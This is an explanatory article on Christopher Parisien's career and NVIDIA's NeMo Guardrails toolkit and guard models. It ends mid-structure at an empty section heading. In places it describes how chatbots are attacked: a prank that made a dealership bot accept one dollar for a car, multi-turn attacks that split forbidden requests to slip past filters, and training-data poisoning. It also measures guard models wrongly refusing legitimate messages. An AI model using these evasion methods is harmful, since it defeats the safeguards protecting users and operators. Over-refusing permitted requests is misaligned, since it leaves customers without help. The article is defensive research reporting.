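# Christopher Parisien on NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails and conversational AI safety

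## Christopher Parisien's career and the problem of controlling chatbots

Christopher Parisien is a computational linguist who manages applied research at NVIDIA, the American company best known for the chips that run many AI systems. He works on how businesses can get customer-facing chatbots to stay on their assigned topics, refuse harmful requests and resist attempts to trick them. He co-authored NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit that lets developers write rules for a chatbot and enforce them from outside the underlying model. He also co-authored NVIDIA datasets and models intended to produce the same behavior through training. Because he has worked on both approaches, his publications allow a fairly direct comparison of the two.

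Nearly all of that work is joint. Parisien is fourth of five authors on the NeMo Guardrails paper, ninth of ten on a 2025 conference tutorial about guardrails, and last of four on *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), which sets out NVIDIA's policy for severe AI risks. The ideas in these documents belong to the groups that wrote them, and the bylines don't show which were his.

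### Neurons, then verbs

Parisien earned a Bachelor of Mathematics from the University of Waterloo, in Ontario, in 2006. He was a member of its Centre for Theoretical Neuroscience, where, according to his student web page, he modeled biologically plausible neural inhibition. Simulated networks often let one neuron excite some of its neighbors and inhibit others, which real cortical neurons generally do not do. In 2008 he published a paper on this problem with Charles Anderson and Chris Eliasmith, and an article with the philosopher Paul Thagard on how Stanley, a self-driving Volkswagen, represents the world.

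By then he had moved to the University of Toronto. His master's thesis there presented a program that discovers syntactic categories, such as noun and verb, from speech. For his doctorate, under Suzanne Stevenson, he studied how children learn verbs. His web page gives the example of someone complaining that a new computer is a pain, and that it took "an hour and a half to glummox a paper to my advisor". Parisien made up the verb *glummox*, but any English speaker can tell from the arrangement of the words around it that it has something to do with sending.

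A speaker can also guess that *glummox my advisor a paper* would be acceptable, since *send* and *give* allow both patterns. Linguists call such a pair of patterns an alternation. Even three-year-olds who hear *I gorped Charlie the duck* appear to know that *I gorped the duck to Charlie* means the same thing. Researchers disagreed about what this implies. Some held that young children learn grammar one verb at a time and generalize only after about age four, while others held that they have abstract grammatical knowledge much sooner.

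Parisien and Stevenson (2010), in *Learning verb alternations in a usage-based Bayesian model*, tried to reconcile the two positions by showing that a learner could learn the abstractions from ordinary speech. A Bayesian model starts by assigning probabilities to possible explanations and revises them as data come in. Their model was hierarchical, meaning that it did this at several levels at once. The lowest level represented each use of a verb as a list of grammatical features, such as whether there is an object, a second object, or a prepositional phrase. The next level grouped similar uses into constructions. The level above that estimated, for each verb $v$, the proportions $\pi_v$ of its uses that fall into each construction.

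They built two versions, which differ in where a verb's proportions come from. In the simpler one,

$\pi_v \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha\beta)$

where $\beta$ is the average pattern across all verbs and $\alpha$ controls how closely individual verbs stick to it. (A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over sets of proportions.) The richer version also sorts verbs into classes, and replaces the overall average with $\phi_c$, the average for the verb's own class $c$:

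$\pi_v \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha_1\phi_c)$

After one or two examples of a new verb such as *gorp*, the simpler version has little to use except the general patterns of English verbs. The richer version can group *gorp* with *give* and *show* and infer that it also allows their other pattern.

Parisien and Stevenson ran both versions on speech that adults had directed at twelve British children between about two and three years old. The two versions behaved alike on familiar verbs. To test new verbs, they presented an invented verb in one form of the alternation and checked whether the model then rated the other form as more likely than an unrelated construction of about the same frequency. They concluded that learning constructions is not enough to explain what children do, and that a learner must also infer classes of verbs. They corrected many of the relevant sentences by hand because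 the automatic parser made so many errors on them. They presented the model as a demonstration of what a learner could extract from the speech, and did not claim that children's minds work through the same steps.

A year later, Parisien and Stevenson (2011) addressed the *glummox* question itself, how form reveals meaning, in *Generalizing between form and meaning using learned verb classes*. They added rough information about meaning to the model, such as whether the subject is animate and whether the event involves motion or a change of state. The data were now about 170,000 verb uses in speech to a single British boy. They then gave the model 24 uses of an invented verb with the meaning left blank, and compared two candidate meanings, one like *break* and one like *laugh*. When the verb appeared freely with or without an object, as *break* does, the model strongly favored the *break* meaning.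 It favored the *laugh* meaning only when the verb never took an object and its subjects were always animate. Two-year-olds make a similar inference in experiments where they hear a new verb in conversation and then pick the matching video.

This line of work became his doctoral thesis, which Parisien (2011) titled *Hierarchical Bayesian Models of Verb Learning in Children*.

### Virtual assistants, medical records and NVIDIA

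Parisien then went into industry, where he helped build what the University of Waterloo calls the first generation of mainstream chatbots, developed systems for interpreting medical records, and served as chief technology officer of NexJ Health, a health platform for patients. The fullest outline of those years, the university's announcement of a talk by him (*NVIDIA Lecture*, 2025), has no dates.

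His early work at NVIDIA seems to have continued in the same direction. NVIDIA's *Christopher Parisien*, an undated staff biography, introduced him as an applied scientist working on conversational AI for healthcare. The one post listed there under his name is about patients who begin to forget their doctor's advice after a video call. It shows developers how to address this with Riva, NVIDIA's speech software. According to NVIDIA's summary, the application sends audio from the patient's browser to Riva, which transcribes it during the call, and a second model, fine-tuned on clinical notes, tags the medical terms in the transcript.

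By February 2025 he was Senior Manager of Applied Research, his most recent title on record. The University of Waterloo described his focus as bringing trustworthy language models to large enterprises. This is narrower than making AI safe in general. A bank or an insurer wants a chatbot that does not insult anyone or help anyone build a weapon, but also does not discuss politics, recommend a competitor or promise a discount.

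### From scripts to language models

Companies used chatbots long before the current kind existed, and the older ones were easy to control. A developer wrote a closed list of intents, the things a user might want, and collected sample phrasings for each. Suppose a customer tells a pharmacy's chatbot that she is nearly out of blood pressure pills. A classifier matches her message to the intent "refill prescription", and another component extracts details, in this case the type of medicine. A dialogue manager compares those details with a checklist, finds that the pickup location is missing, and sends the question a developer wrote to request it. When the checklist is full, the program places the order.

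Such a program can misread a message, but every sentence it sends follows a script or template that somebody at the company approved. It is also rigid. If the customer asks whether she can drink grapefruit juice with the pills, and nobody created an intent for that, she gets an apology or, worse, a refill form. Each new ability requires more intents, sample phrasings and branches in the script.

Developers build modern chatbots on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and generate replies. An LLM does not need a list of intents. Because it composes a new answer each time, it can handle the grapefruit question, a misspelled drug name or a change of mind halfway through an order, but nobody can read through all its possible answers before launch.

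The resulting failures are well known. The pharmacy's assistant will probably help with a history essay if a customer asks, since its training rewarded helpfulness and the request is reasonable. It may also invent facts. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a refund policy that the airline's website chatbot had made up. Users can also try jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model break its safety rules. A similar but milder trick made the news in December 2023, when a user, as a prank, instructed a California car dealership's chatbot to agree with whatever the customer said, and then got it to accept an offer of one dollar for a Chevrolet Tahoe. People with worse purposes use the same kind of trick.

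In the abstract of *Guardrails and Security for LLMs*, a tutorial Parisien co-authored, Rebedea, Derczynski and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to the same shift from single-task systems to models that can attempt almost any task. They wrote that robust guardrails are still hard to enforce after a model has been trained to be helpful and harmless, and that a model that withstands crude attacks may fail against sophisticated ones.

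### Rails inside the model and outside it

By training, they meant alignment, which makes a model helpful and less likely to produce harmful output. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred.

A guardrail, or rail, is a constraint on what a chatbot may discuss, say or do. In *NeMo Guardrails*, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues distinguished embedded rails from programmable ones. Embedded rails are trained into a particular model, for instance through alignment. Programmable rails are written by a developer and enforced by separate software while the chatbot runs. They described programmable rails as independent of the underlying LLM and interpretable, meaning that a person can read the rule.

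Suppose the pharmacy wants its assistant never to give advice on doses. To embed that rail, it would train the model on many conversations in which an assistant declines such questions. The chatbot would then need no extra components at run time. But the pharmacy must have access to a model it can train, it must repeat the training if it changes models, and it cannot read the rule in the model. To program the rail, a developer would write an instruction in a file to give the pharmacist's phone number when a customer asks about a dose. The staff could read this instruction, correct it the same afternoon and keep it when they switch model suppliers.

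But the rule takes effect only if the software recognizes that a message is about a dose, and customers can ask about doses in many ways. If a language model does the recognizing, it brings back some of the unpredictability that the rule was supposed to remove. A readable rule therefore does not guarantee a predictable chatbot, and it is worth measuring how often the recognition fails.

Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues took inspiration for the runtime in their programmable approach from dialogue management, the part of older assistants that decided what happened next. NVIDIA introduced the toolkit to developers as a complement to alignment through human feedback.

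Guard models, which are trained to classify messages as safe, unsafe or off topic, fall between the two types of rail. Like embedded rails, they learn what to block from training, but they run separately from the chatbot they protect, and developers can add or remove them like any other software.

### A lecture and a tutorial

Parisien has presented this work both alone and with others. He was the sole speaker for the NVIDIA Lecture at Waterloo, scheduled for one hour on February 4, 2025, where he was to introduce the main functions of NeMo Guardrails to students interested in machine learning. The university's announcement gives the subject but not his argument, so it doesn't show where he might differ from his co-authors.

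Ten researchers from NVIDIA, the Allen Institute for AI and four universities prepared the tutorial for the July 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Vienna. The program in ACL's *Guardrails and Security for LLMs* (2025) lists three hours of topics without naming a presenter for any of them, so no part of the tutorial can be credited to Parisien in particular. The contact address on the slides is Traian Rebedea's.

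Much of the program covered attacks. One 25-minute session dealt with attacks on alignment itself, including data poisoning, in which someone plants examples in the training data to make the finished model misbehave. An embedded rail can therefore be compromised before deployment. Another session, on dialogue, covered attacks that unfold over several turns. These are hard to catch with a filter that checks messages one at a time, because an attacker can split a forbidden request into steps that each look innocent. The session on content safety raised a more basic problem. According to the ACL (2025) slides, there are "too many non-standard taxonomies" of risk. Different guard models use different lists of what counts as harmful, so two of them can disagree about a message without either one malfunctioning.

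The tutorial also sorted safety measures by when they act, a finer division than embedded versus programmable. In the ACL slides, the training-time measure is alignment. Inference-time measures steer the reply as the model produces it, for example by adjusting the numbers that pass through the network or changing how the model picks the next word. The post-inference measures in the slides include safety classifiers and "complex ad-hoc systems", with NeMo Guardrails as the example.

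A group led from NVIDIA modestly describes NVIDIA's own toolkit as "ad hoc." "Post-inference" is also imprecise, because the toolkit processes the user's message before the chatbot writes an answer, and can determine then what kind of answer that will be.

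## The case for rules outside the model: NeMo Guardrails and Colang

The best argument for keeping a chatbot's rules outside the model is that the company running the chatbot can then choose them. Rules built in through alignment are general and chosen by whoever trained the model, and adding a new one takes a large set of human ratings, as Rebedea and colleagues pointed out in the 2023 NeMo Guardrails paper. The company can add a rule outside the model by writing a few lines in a text file.

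Companies also want different behavior from their assistants. A brewery and a children's hospital would answer a question about beer differently, and general training won't suit both. Rebedea and colleagues made a similar point about harmful content, where each organization can edit its rails to match its own view of what to allow. Other rules concern the order of events. A bank may want its assistant to confirm a customer's identity before mentioning a balance, which is easy to write as a procedure but awkward to teach through examples of better and worse answers.

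Sometimes a company has to change models. OpenAI, for example, has retired text-davinci-003, which did best at recognizing topics in the toolkit's first tests. A company can keep rules in a separate file when it changes models, though judging by the same tests, they might not work as well with the next one.

### The 2023 launch

NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails on April 25, 2023. Jonathan Cohen, NVIDIA's vice president of applied research and a co-author of the later paper, described three kinds of rail in the launch post, *Right on Track*. Topical rails would, for example, stop a customer service assistant from answering questions about the weather. Safety rails would filter out unwanted language and restrict references to credible sources. Security rails would let a chatbot connect only to outside applications known to be safe. Cohen wrote that NVIDIA had designed the toolkit to work with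 all LLMs, that it came out of several years of research, and that developers did not need to be machine learning experts to use it.

An unsigned NVIDIA technical post listed more problems for safety rails to address, including bias and attempts to trick the chatbot into inappropriate answers. It also made the more careful claim that the toolkit could help make applications "more deterministic and reliable".

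Cohen went further with reporters. AIwire's *Nvidia’s AI Safety Tool Protects Against Bot Hallucinations* (2023) quoted him as saying that NVIDIA made the system programmable "precisely so that you have total control over what this logic is". He gave the example of restricting the LLM to a list of approved software interfaces. Parisien made none of these launch statements.

A developer does have "total control" over what happens once the software has classified a message as political. But an LLM does the classifying, using a kind of label that Parisien had worked on the year before.

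### Labels in plain English

Intents in older assistants usually have terse names such as "check_balance". A conventional classifier treats each name as an arbitrary tag, so the words in it don't help the classifier pick an intent from the list.

Sreedhar and Parisien (2022), in *Prompt Learning for Domain Adaptation in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, had an LLM write the label instead. They replaced "check_balance" with "check balance in bank account" and called such a phrase a canonical form. The term comes from semantic parsing, where experts write grammars that turn sentences into a standard form a computer can process. Sreedhar and Parisien wrote their labels by hand, without a grammar. They wanted medium-length phrases, because a model struggles with new subjects when labels are terse and is more likely to make things up when they are very long.

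Because the labels are made of ordinary words, the model can recombine those words. If its training includes flight reservations labeled "buy flight roundtrip tickets", it can label a customer's request for a return bus trip "buy bus roundtrip tickets", even if that label never appeared in training.

They left the LLM unchanged and used p-tuning to train a small separate network that produces 100 vectors (lists of numbers). They added these vectors to the prompt in front of each user message. The vectors work like an instruction but don't correspond to any words. To score the result, they matched each phrase the model wrote to the closest label on the official list.

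This training included flight and restaurant bookings but no bus or hotel bookings. Their largest model, with 5 billion parameters, labeled 79% of the bus messages and 47% of the hotel messages correctly. After further training on ten examples from the new subject, it reached 94% on each. On commands for smart-home devices, which resembled nothing in the training data, it got 2% right without examples. So the method extends to neighboring subjects, but a developer who wants to cover a subject unlike the training data still has to supply examples.

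The wording of the labels also had a large effect on accuracy. In an early version, the label for a one-way flight search was "search tickets for flight one way". The model associated the word *ticket* with flights, so it classified bus passengers' ticket requests as flight searches, and its accuracy on bus messages was 21%. Sreedhar and Parisien changed the label to "search for flights one way", and accuracy rose to the 79% above. Both labels are readable, so few people would have spotted the problem by reading them.

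### A political question in three stages

NeMo Guardrails uses canonical forms in Colang, NVIDIA's language for writing conversation rules. Rebedea and colleagues considered flow charts and similar older tools a poor fit for the loose conversations people have with LLMs, and they made Colang a mix of English and Python so that programmers could pick it up quickly. A pharmacy that wants its assistant to stay out of politics could write this:

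```
define user ask about politics
  "Who should I vote for?"
  "Is the governor doing a good job?"
  "What do you think of the new tax law?"

define flow decline politics
  user ask about politics
  bot decline to discuss politics

define bot decline to discuss politics
  "I can't discuss politics, but I can help with prescriptions."
```

The first block gives a canonical form and some examples of it. The flow defines what should happen when a message is labeled with that form, and the last block supplies the reply.

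Suppose a customer writes, "Are those crooks in the statehouse ever going to fix drug prices?" This isn't one of the stored examples, so the software finds the examples closest to it in meaning. It puts them in a prompt with their labels, along with a description of the chatbot's job, a sample conversation and the conversation so far. The LLM then writes a label for the new message. The software sets the model's temperature, which controls how much its wording varies, to zero for this stage.

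The label should be "ask about politics", but the question is also about drug prices, and the pharmacy may well have a label for those. Either label would be reasonable, but only "ask about politics" triggers the rule.

If the label matches a flow, the dialogue manager reads the next step from the file without calling the LLM. If no flow matches, the LLM generates the next step. Rebedea and colleagues gave the example of a travel chatbot with a flow for booking bus tickets. When a customer wants a flight instead, the LLM should generate a similar flow. This makes the toolkit more flexible than scripted assistants, but it also means that when a political question gets a label that matches no flow, the pharmacy again depends on the LLM to choose the next step.

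In the last stage, the LLM normally writes a reply to fit the chosen step, at a higher temperature so that the wording varies. Here the software can instead send a sentence the pharmacy has supplied. Going through all three stages adds cost and delay because it takes several LLM calls, while an ordinary chatbot needs only one.

### How often the labels were right

Rebedea and colleagues tested the labeling on messages that researchers had collected for older assistants. One set had 231 banking messages, three for each of 77 intents. The team wrote a canonical form for every intent, stored example messages, and counted how often each LLM produced the correct label.

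| Model | Exact label | Exact or similar label |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 77% | 82% |
| llama2-13b-chat | 76% | not reported |
| falcon-7b-instruct | 70% | 76% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 38% | 73% |
| dolly-v2-3b | 32% | 62% |

The number of examples the developer supplied made a large difference. With all the available examples, text-davinci-003 got 77% of the labels exactly right. With three per intent it got 65%, and with one it got 50%. Rebedea and colleagues advised storing at least three per intent.

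The low score for gpt-3.5-turbo came largely from paraphrasing. It might write "report missing card" where the file had "report lost card", a reasonable label that doesn't match anything in the file. Accepting labels with a similar meaning nearly doubled its score but added another setting to adjust, the degree of similarity required for a match. The toolkit would run with all LLMs, as NVIDIA claimed, but how well a given set of rules worked depended a good deal on the model.

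A rule against politics could fail more or less often than these figures suggest. Telling 77 kinds of banking question apart is probably harder than telling politics from prescriptions, and text-davinci-003 reached 89% on a set of general small talk with broader categories. But the messages in the banking test all belonged to known categories, and nobody wrote them to get around a rule, whereas a user who wants the chatbot's opinion of the governor can keep rephrasing the question.

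### Checking facts, inventions and harm

A topical rail steers the conversation. An execution rail is Python code that a flow can call, and developers add one to inspect what a user or the chatbot has written. The 2023 toolkit came with several execution rails for safety, all of which worked by sending an additional prompt to an LLM.

The fact-checking rail is for chatbots that look up documents before answering. It has an LLM judge, yes or no, whether the retrieved passage supports the draft reply. If the answer is no, the flow can delete the draft and tell the user the chatbot doesn't know. The rail can only compare the reply with the document, so if the pharmacy's leaflet is out of date, an out-of-date answer will pass.

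Rebedea and colleagues tested it on a public collection of questions, passages and answers. They had text-davinci-003 rewrite correct answers into similar ones that the passage did not support, and used equal numbers of each. Both text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo judged 80% correctly, against 50% for guessing. Text-davinci-003 was better at approving supported answers, and gpt-3.5-turbo was better at catching unsupported ones. Text-davinci-003 had written the unsupported answers itself, which could have helped or hurt its score.

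When there is no document to check against, the hallucination rail has the LLM answer the same question several times at a high temperature, then judge whether the answers agree. The idea is that facts the model has learned will tend to recur, while invented details will change between attempts. The check therefore misses errors that the model repeats in every answer. If the answers conflict, the sample flow leaves the reply in place and adds a warning.

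The test for this rail used 20 questions with false premises, such as when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established. To pass, the system had to recognize that the question had no answer or warn that its reply might be wrong. Text-davinci-003 could not do this alone, and the rail caught 70% of the questions. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the main text gives a rise from 65% to 95%, but the appendix puts the gain at 25%. If that means 25 percentage points, the result would be 90%, a difference of one question. A more serious limitation is that the test included no ordinary questions, so a rail that flagged every reply would have scored 100%.

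Moderation uses two rails. The input rail, also called the jailbreak rail, has an LLM judge whether the user's message would make a language model break its rules. The output rail has it judge whether the reply is "legal, ethical and not harmful to any person". The sample code for the output rail blocks the reply if the LLM's answer contains the letters "no". A plain "yes" lets the reply through, but "Yes, nothing wrong here" would block it because "nothing" contains "no".

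Rebedea and colleagues tried these rails on 200 prompts from two datasets published by Anthropic. Half were genuine requests for help, and half were prompts that human raters had scored as most successful at drawing inappropriate answers from a language model. Without the rails, gpt-3.5-turbo blocked 93% of the harmful prompts and none of the helpful ones. With both rails, it blocked about 99% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the helpful ones. Text-davinci-003, which had much weaker embedded rails, blocked 24% of the harmful prompts without the added rails. With both, it blocked 97% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the helpful ones.

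The improvement for text-davinci-003 is impressive, since the same model had answered three quarters of these prompts without the rails. It could often identify a harmful request that it would otherwise have answered. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the rails stopped about six more prompts out of 100 and caused two false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many of a company's real users are malicious. The prompts were also written before the toolkit came out, so none were designed to get past the rails as well as the chatbot.

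Counting moderation as a success for rules outside the model is also a little misleading. The developer can edit the question put to the LLM, but the answer depends on what that LLM learned about harm in training, so the software in effect uses an embedded rail a second and third time. Rebedea and colleagues specified a "powerful, well-aligned" LLM for the job.

Parisien and his coauthors reached a similar conclusion, writing that programmable rails were not a perfect solution and that, whenever possible, developers should not use the toolkit on its own, especially for safety. They recommended combining it with embedded rails and testing the result thoroughly before release. They were more confident about topical rails, where training a special model for every company's subject matter would be impractical. They also planned to supplement the prompts with models trained for particular checks,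 and NVIDIA later did so with its NemoGuard models.

### The toolkit since 2023

The software has changed a great deal since those tests. The latest version, 0.25.0, came out on November 19, 2026, according to pepy.tech's *nemoguardrails*, a page of download statistics. The same page lists 5.3 million downloads in total and about 479,000 in the latest 30 days. Those figures include repeat downloads by automated systems each time they test a program, so the software must have far fewer users.

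NVIDIA's *Overview* now sorts rails by where they act. Input rails check the user's message and can block or alter it, for instance by masking a phone number. Dialog rails have the same function as the topical flows above. Retrieval rails check passages from documents before they reach the LLM, and output rails check the reply. The term "execution rail" is narrower than it was in 2023 and now refers to checks on the inputs and outputs of the tools an LLM uses.

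Those tools have become more important as companies move from chatbots to agents, which carry out tasks. NVIDIA added support for tool use and multi-agent workflows in version 0.17.0, and the next version allowed developers to apply rails to the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. A pharmacy could therefore check an assistant's refill order before it goes through, which matters more than checking the message the assistant sends afterward.

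Colang has moved more slowly. NVIDIA rebuilt the language as Colang 2.0, which can run several flows at once and handle voice and gestures as well as text. When version 0.9.0 of the toolkit came out, NVIDIA expected Colang 2.0 to leave beta and become the default in version 0.11.0. But NVIDIA's *Colang Guide* still lists Colang 2.0 as a beta and Colang 1.0, the version in the example above, as the default. Developers also can't yet use all of the toolkit's ready-made rails in Colang 2.0.

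NVIDIA has built a faster engine, IORails, for input and output checks. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, it can run every ready-made check that doesn't depend on information from Colang. A company can now use the toolkit mainly to run a series of filters, with few or no conversation rules. But the dialogue flows still distinguish the toolkit from others. NVIDIA wrote in its project description that it knew of no other guardrails toolkit that could also model the conversation between user and LLM.

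In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, written for the first, alpha releases, NVIDIA did not recommend using the toolkit in production, meaning with real customers, because the software was still changing and might behave unexpectedly. NVIDIA kept a similar notice on the beta releases as late as version 0.17.0, in the fall of 2025. By the spring of 2026, when version 0.21.0 was current, the notice was gone from the project description, but a milder caution remained that the built-in rails "may or may not be suitable" for a particular use.

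NVIDIA now recommends a paid version for production. Its *NeMo Guardrails Microservice for Production* describes the free library's server as suitable for prototypes, development and testing, and for building rails directly into an application. The paid microservice is for companies that need high availability and support. It runs on the same library, so paying for it makes the service more dependable but doesn't make the rails better at recognizing a jailbreak.

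NVIDIA has recently fixed two faults in the checks themselves. Before version 0.24.0, IORails could count a check as passed when it failed to interpret the content-safety model's verdict. The server could also report a pass when the checks a developer had requested could not run on the messages supplied. IORails now also blocks a reply if a check on it fails partway through streaming.

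## The case for trained models: staying on topic and screening content

In 2023 Rebedea and colleagues thought it impractical to train a separate model for every company's subject matter. A year later three of them, including Parisien, helped train a model to follow whatever topic rules a company puts in its instructions, so the company would not need its own model.

In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) called this ability topic-following. The pharmacy would describe in ordinary English what its assistant may discuss, what it should avoid and how a conversation should go. This description goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions an LLM receives before the user's first message. The researchers compared this approach with NeMo Guardrails' special-purpose language and called natural-language rules "more accessible and intuitive".

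The pharmacy's staff could still read and edit the rules, and would avoid the extra LLM calls that Colang's three stages require. But no separate software would enforce the rules, so whether the model followed them would depend on how well the training had worked. Parisien was listed last among the paper's five authors.

### Teaching a model to decline harmless requests

Alignment trains LLMs extensively to refuse harmful requests, but does little to train them to refuse harmless requests outside their assigned task. Sreedhar and colleagues used other LLMs to write examples of these off-topic requests. They chose nine domains, including health, banking and taxes. For each domain, GPT-4-turbo proposed 60 scenarios, such as scheduling an eye exam, and wrote detailed instructions for an assistant in each scenario. An LLM then wrote two conversations per scenario in which the assistant followed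 its instructions, and five off-topic user messages, called distractors, to insert into each conversation. In a flight-booking scenario, a distractor might ask how to get a pilot's license.

That made 1,080 conversations and 5,400 distractors. The assistant responded to every distractor with the same apology, saying it could answer only questions related to the scenario. The team made one version of the conversations with GPT-4-turbo and another with Mixtral, an open model, partly because OpenAI's terms ruled out commercial use of models trained on the GPT-4-turbo version.

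They scored the results with F1, which combines two rates. Precision, $P$, is the share of the messages treated as distractors that really were distractors. Recall, $R$, is the share of the real distractors that the model caught. Then

$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$

which is low if either rate is low. They kept the banking conversations out of training and used them for the test. Two experts in dialogue systems also wrote five distractors for each of 20 banking conversations.

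| Model | F1, distractors by GPT-4-turbo | F1, distractors by people |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA 43B, before this training | 0.337 | 0.179 |
| Mixtral-Instruct | 0.642 | 0.090 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.815 | 0.675 |
| NVIDIA 43B, trained on GPT-4-turbo data | 0.993 | 0.840 |
| NVIDIA 43B, trained on Mixtral data | 0.938 | 0.870 |

The training clearly worked, even on a subject it had not covered. But the version trained on GPT-4-turbo data caught 99% of the distractors that GPT-4-turbo wrote and only 75% of those that people wrote. GPT-4-turbo's distractors tended to change the subject abruptly. In a conversation with a customer closing a bank account, its distractor was a question about the latest trends in digital payments, while the human expert asked how many transactions were still pending. The expert's question is harder to recognize as a distractor, and a bank might well want its assistant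 to answer it.

The version trained on Mixtral data caught 95% of the human distractors, but it turned away about 3% of legitimate messages, compared with 0.5% for the other version. The conversations averaged ten user messages, so if the errors were independent, a 3% error rate would mean a wrongful refusal in more than a quarter of conversations.

The scoring may also have favored the trained models. Sreedhar and colleagues detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I am sorry" and "related to the scenario". The trained models had been trained on that exact reply thousands of times. The other models were instructed to use it, but if they steered the user back in different words, the test could have counted that as a failure.

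Another experiment placed distractors at different points in 20 conversations. Before the training, NVIDIA's model engaged with 22% of distractors at the first turn and 86% at the ninth. Afterward, those figures fell to zero and 2%. This matters because real customers usually go off topic only after talking for a while.

### Aegis and the question of what is unsafe

Whether a distractor is off topic depends on a company's instructions, but harmful content might seem easier to define once for everyone. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) tried to write such a definition for NVIDIA. The paper lists Shaona Ghosh as the main author and Parisien's contribution as "Management".

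The team combined categories from OpenAI, Google and Meta into a taxonomy of 13 critical risks, including violence, hate and criminal planning. Annotators could also choose "Other" and describe a problem in their own words, which added nine sparser categories, such as malware and unauthorized advice. The team took prompts from Anthropic's public harmlessness data, had the open model Mistral answer them, and collected 26,541 examples. Twelve annotators in the United States labeled them, with at least three judgments per example.

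The annotators agreed about 74% of the time. They had lengthy written guidelines, regular training sessions and audits, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement. One of the cues in the guidelines was whether a text made the annotator uncomfortable, which varies from person to person.

Some of the definitions would also cause trouble for an ordinary business. Under the Aegis policy, a message breaks the privacy rule if it requests or mentions a name, address or phone number, but a pharmacy needs those details to deliver a prescription. Swearing counts as a violation even when it isn't aimed at anyone, so the filter would flag a customer who curses about the price of insulin. The policy is part of the guard model's prompt, so the pharmacy could edit it, but only after noticing the problem.

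Ghosh and colleagues added the label "Needs Caution" for doubtful cases. About 13% of the annotations carry this label. They then trained two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model. The defensive version treats "Needs Caution" as unsafe, and the permissive version treats it as safe.

On Aegis's own test, the defensive version raised Llama Guard's F1 from 0.62 to 0.85, and the permissive version raised it to 0.76. On OpenAI's moderation test, the defensive version lowered F1 from 0.76 to 0.68, while the permissive version scored 0.77. OpenAI's set contains many borderline messages, and a guard that blocks them will score poorly if OpenAI's annotators labeled them acceptable.

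The extra training seems to have taught the model less about harm than the jump in F1 to 0.85 implies. The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well a guard ranks messages by risk, wherever a company sets the cutoff for blocking. On Aegis's test, Llama Guard scored 0.930 on this measure before the extra training and 0.941 after it. Its ranking improved only slightly, so most of the gain in F1 probably came from moving the cutoff.

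### Learning which guard model to trust

No guard was best on every test, and a company can't know in advance which one will suit its customers. Ghosh and colleagues proposed software that learns this from feedback, using a method from the mathematics of prediction with expert advice.

Every guard starts with a weight of 1. When a message arrives, all of them judge it, and the software picks one at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and uses its verdict. Someone then supplies the correct verdict, and the software updates the weight of each guard $i$:

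$w_{i,t+1} = w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta \ell_t(i)}$

Here $\ell_t(i)$ is the guard's loss on message $t$, for example 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. Ghosh and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.05 in one experiment. Each mistake then reduces a guard's weight by about 5%, and after 100 more mistakes than another guard, it has less than 1% of that guard's weight.

The price of having to learn is called regret. If $I_t$ is the guard chosen for message $t$, the regret after $T$ messages is

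$R_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(I_t) - \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i)\right]$

or the expected number of mistakes beyond those of the guard that turns out to have been best. With $K$ guards, and a suitable $\eta$, it grows no faster than $\sqrt{T \log K}$, even in the worst case. For 3 guards and 10,000 messages, that is $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times \ln 3} \approx 105$, or about 0.01 extra mistakes per message, up to a constant factor. Four times as many messages would only double the total, so the average cost keeps falling.

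This guarantee only compares the software with the best guard on the list. If all three miss a certain kind of threat, so will the combination. The method also needs a correct verdict after each message. GPT-4 supplied it in the experiment, and Ghosh and colleagues suggested that a company's compliance staff could do so in practice. Because staff can't check everything, the proposal alternates short periods of feedback with much longer ones in which the leading guard works alone. The guarantee doesn't cover those longer periods.

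### Aegis 2.0 and NemoGuard

The first Aegis labels applied to whole exchanges. If a user asked how to mail a bomb and the chatbot refused, annotators could mark the exchange unsafe even though the reply was safe. A guard model trained on such labels may learn to block refusals.

Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, therefore had three open LLMs judge each reply in the unsafe exchanges and used the majority verdict as its label. In one version of their guard, the new labels raised F1 for replies on WildGuardTest from 0.511 to 0.753. They had picked the three LLMs for their agreement with WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI whose license kept NVIDIA from using it directly. Some of WildGuard's criteria for harm therefore probably carried over into Aegis, and the comparison on WildGuard's own test slightly overstates the improvement.

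The new dataset had 34,248 samples, including 5,200 refusals that an LLM wrote on request. Its license allows commercial use. The paper repeats the first paper's totals of 86,736 annotations and 74% agreement. Those totals can't describe the larger dataset if each sample had three annotations, so the level of agreement on the new material is unclear. Parisien is the last of seven authors, and the first three share the main credit.

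The best guard trained on this data averaged 0.816 across four tests, compared with 0.764 for Llama Guard 3, which Meta built from the same base model. WildGuard averaged 0.828, but it was trained on roughly 92,000 samples, and three of the four tests resembled its training data. Ghosh and colleagues reasonably described their guard as on par with WildGuard.

They got their best guard by adding the topic-following conversations to the safety data. This helped most with rules that the safety training had not included. F1 rose from 0.895 to 0.941 on requests for medical advice, and from 0.699 to 0.772 on requests for explicit images. Both kinds of data train a model to compare a message with written rules, so it makes sense that practice with one helps with the other. However, the test prompts were synthetic, and human-written prompts had proved harder in the topic-following work.

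In January 2025 NVIDIA turned this research into three NemoGuard services that developers can call from NeMo Guardrails. One screens for harmful content, one checks whether a message is on topic, and one detects jailbreaks. The first two are 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. With these services, a company no longer needed a general-purpose LLM for input and output checks.

### Guard models that give reasons

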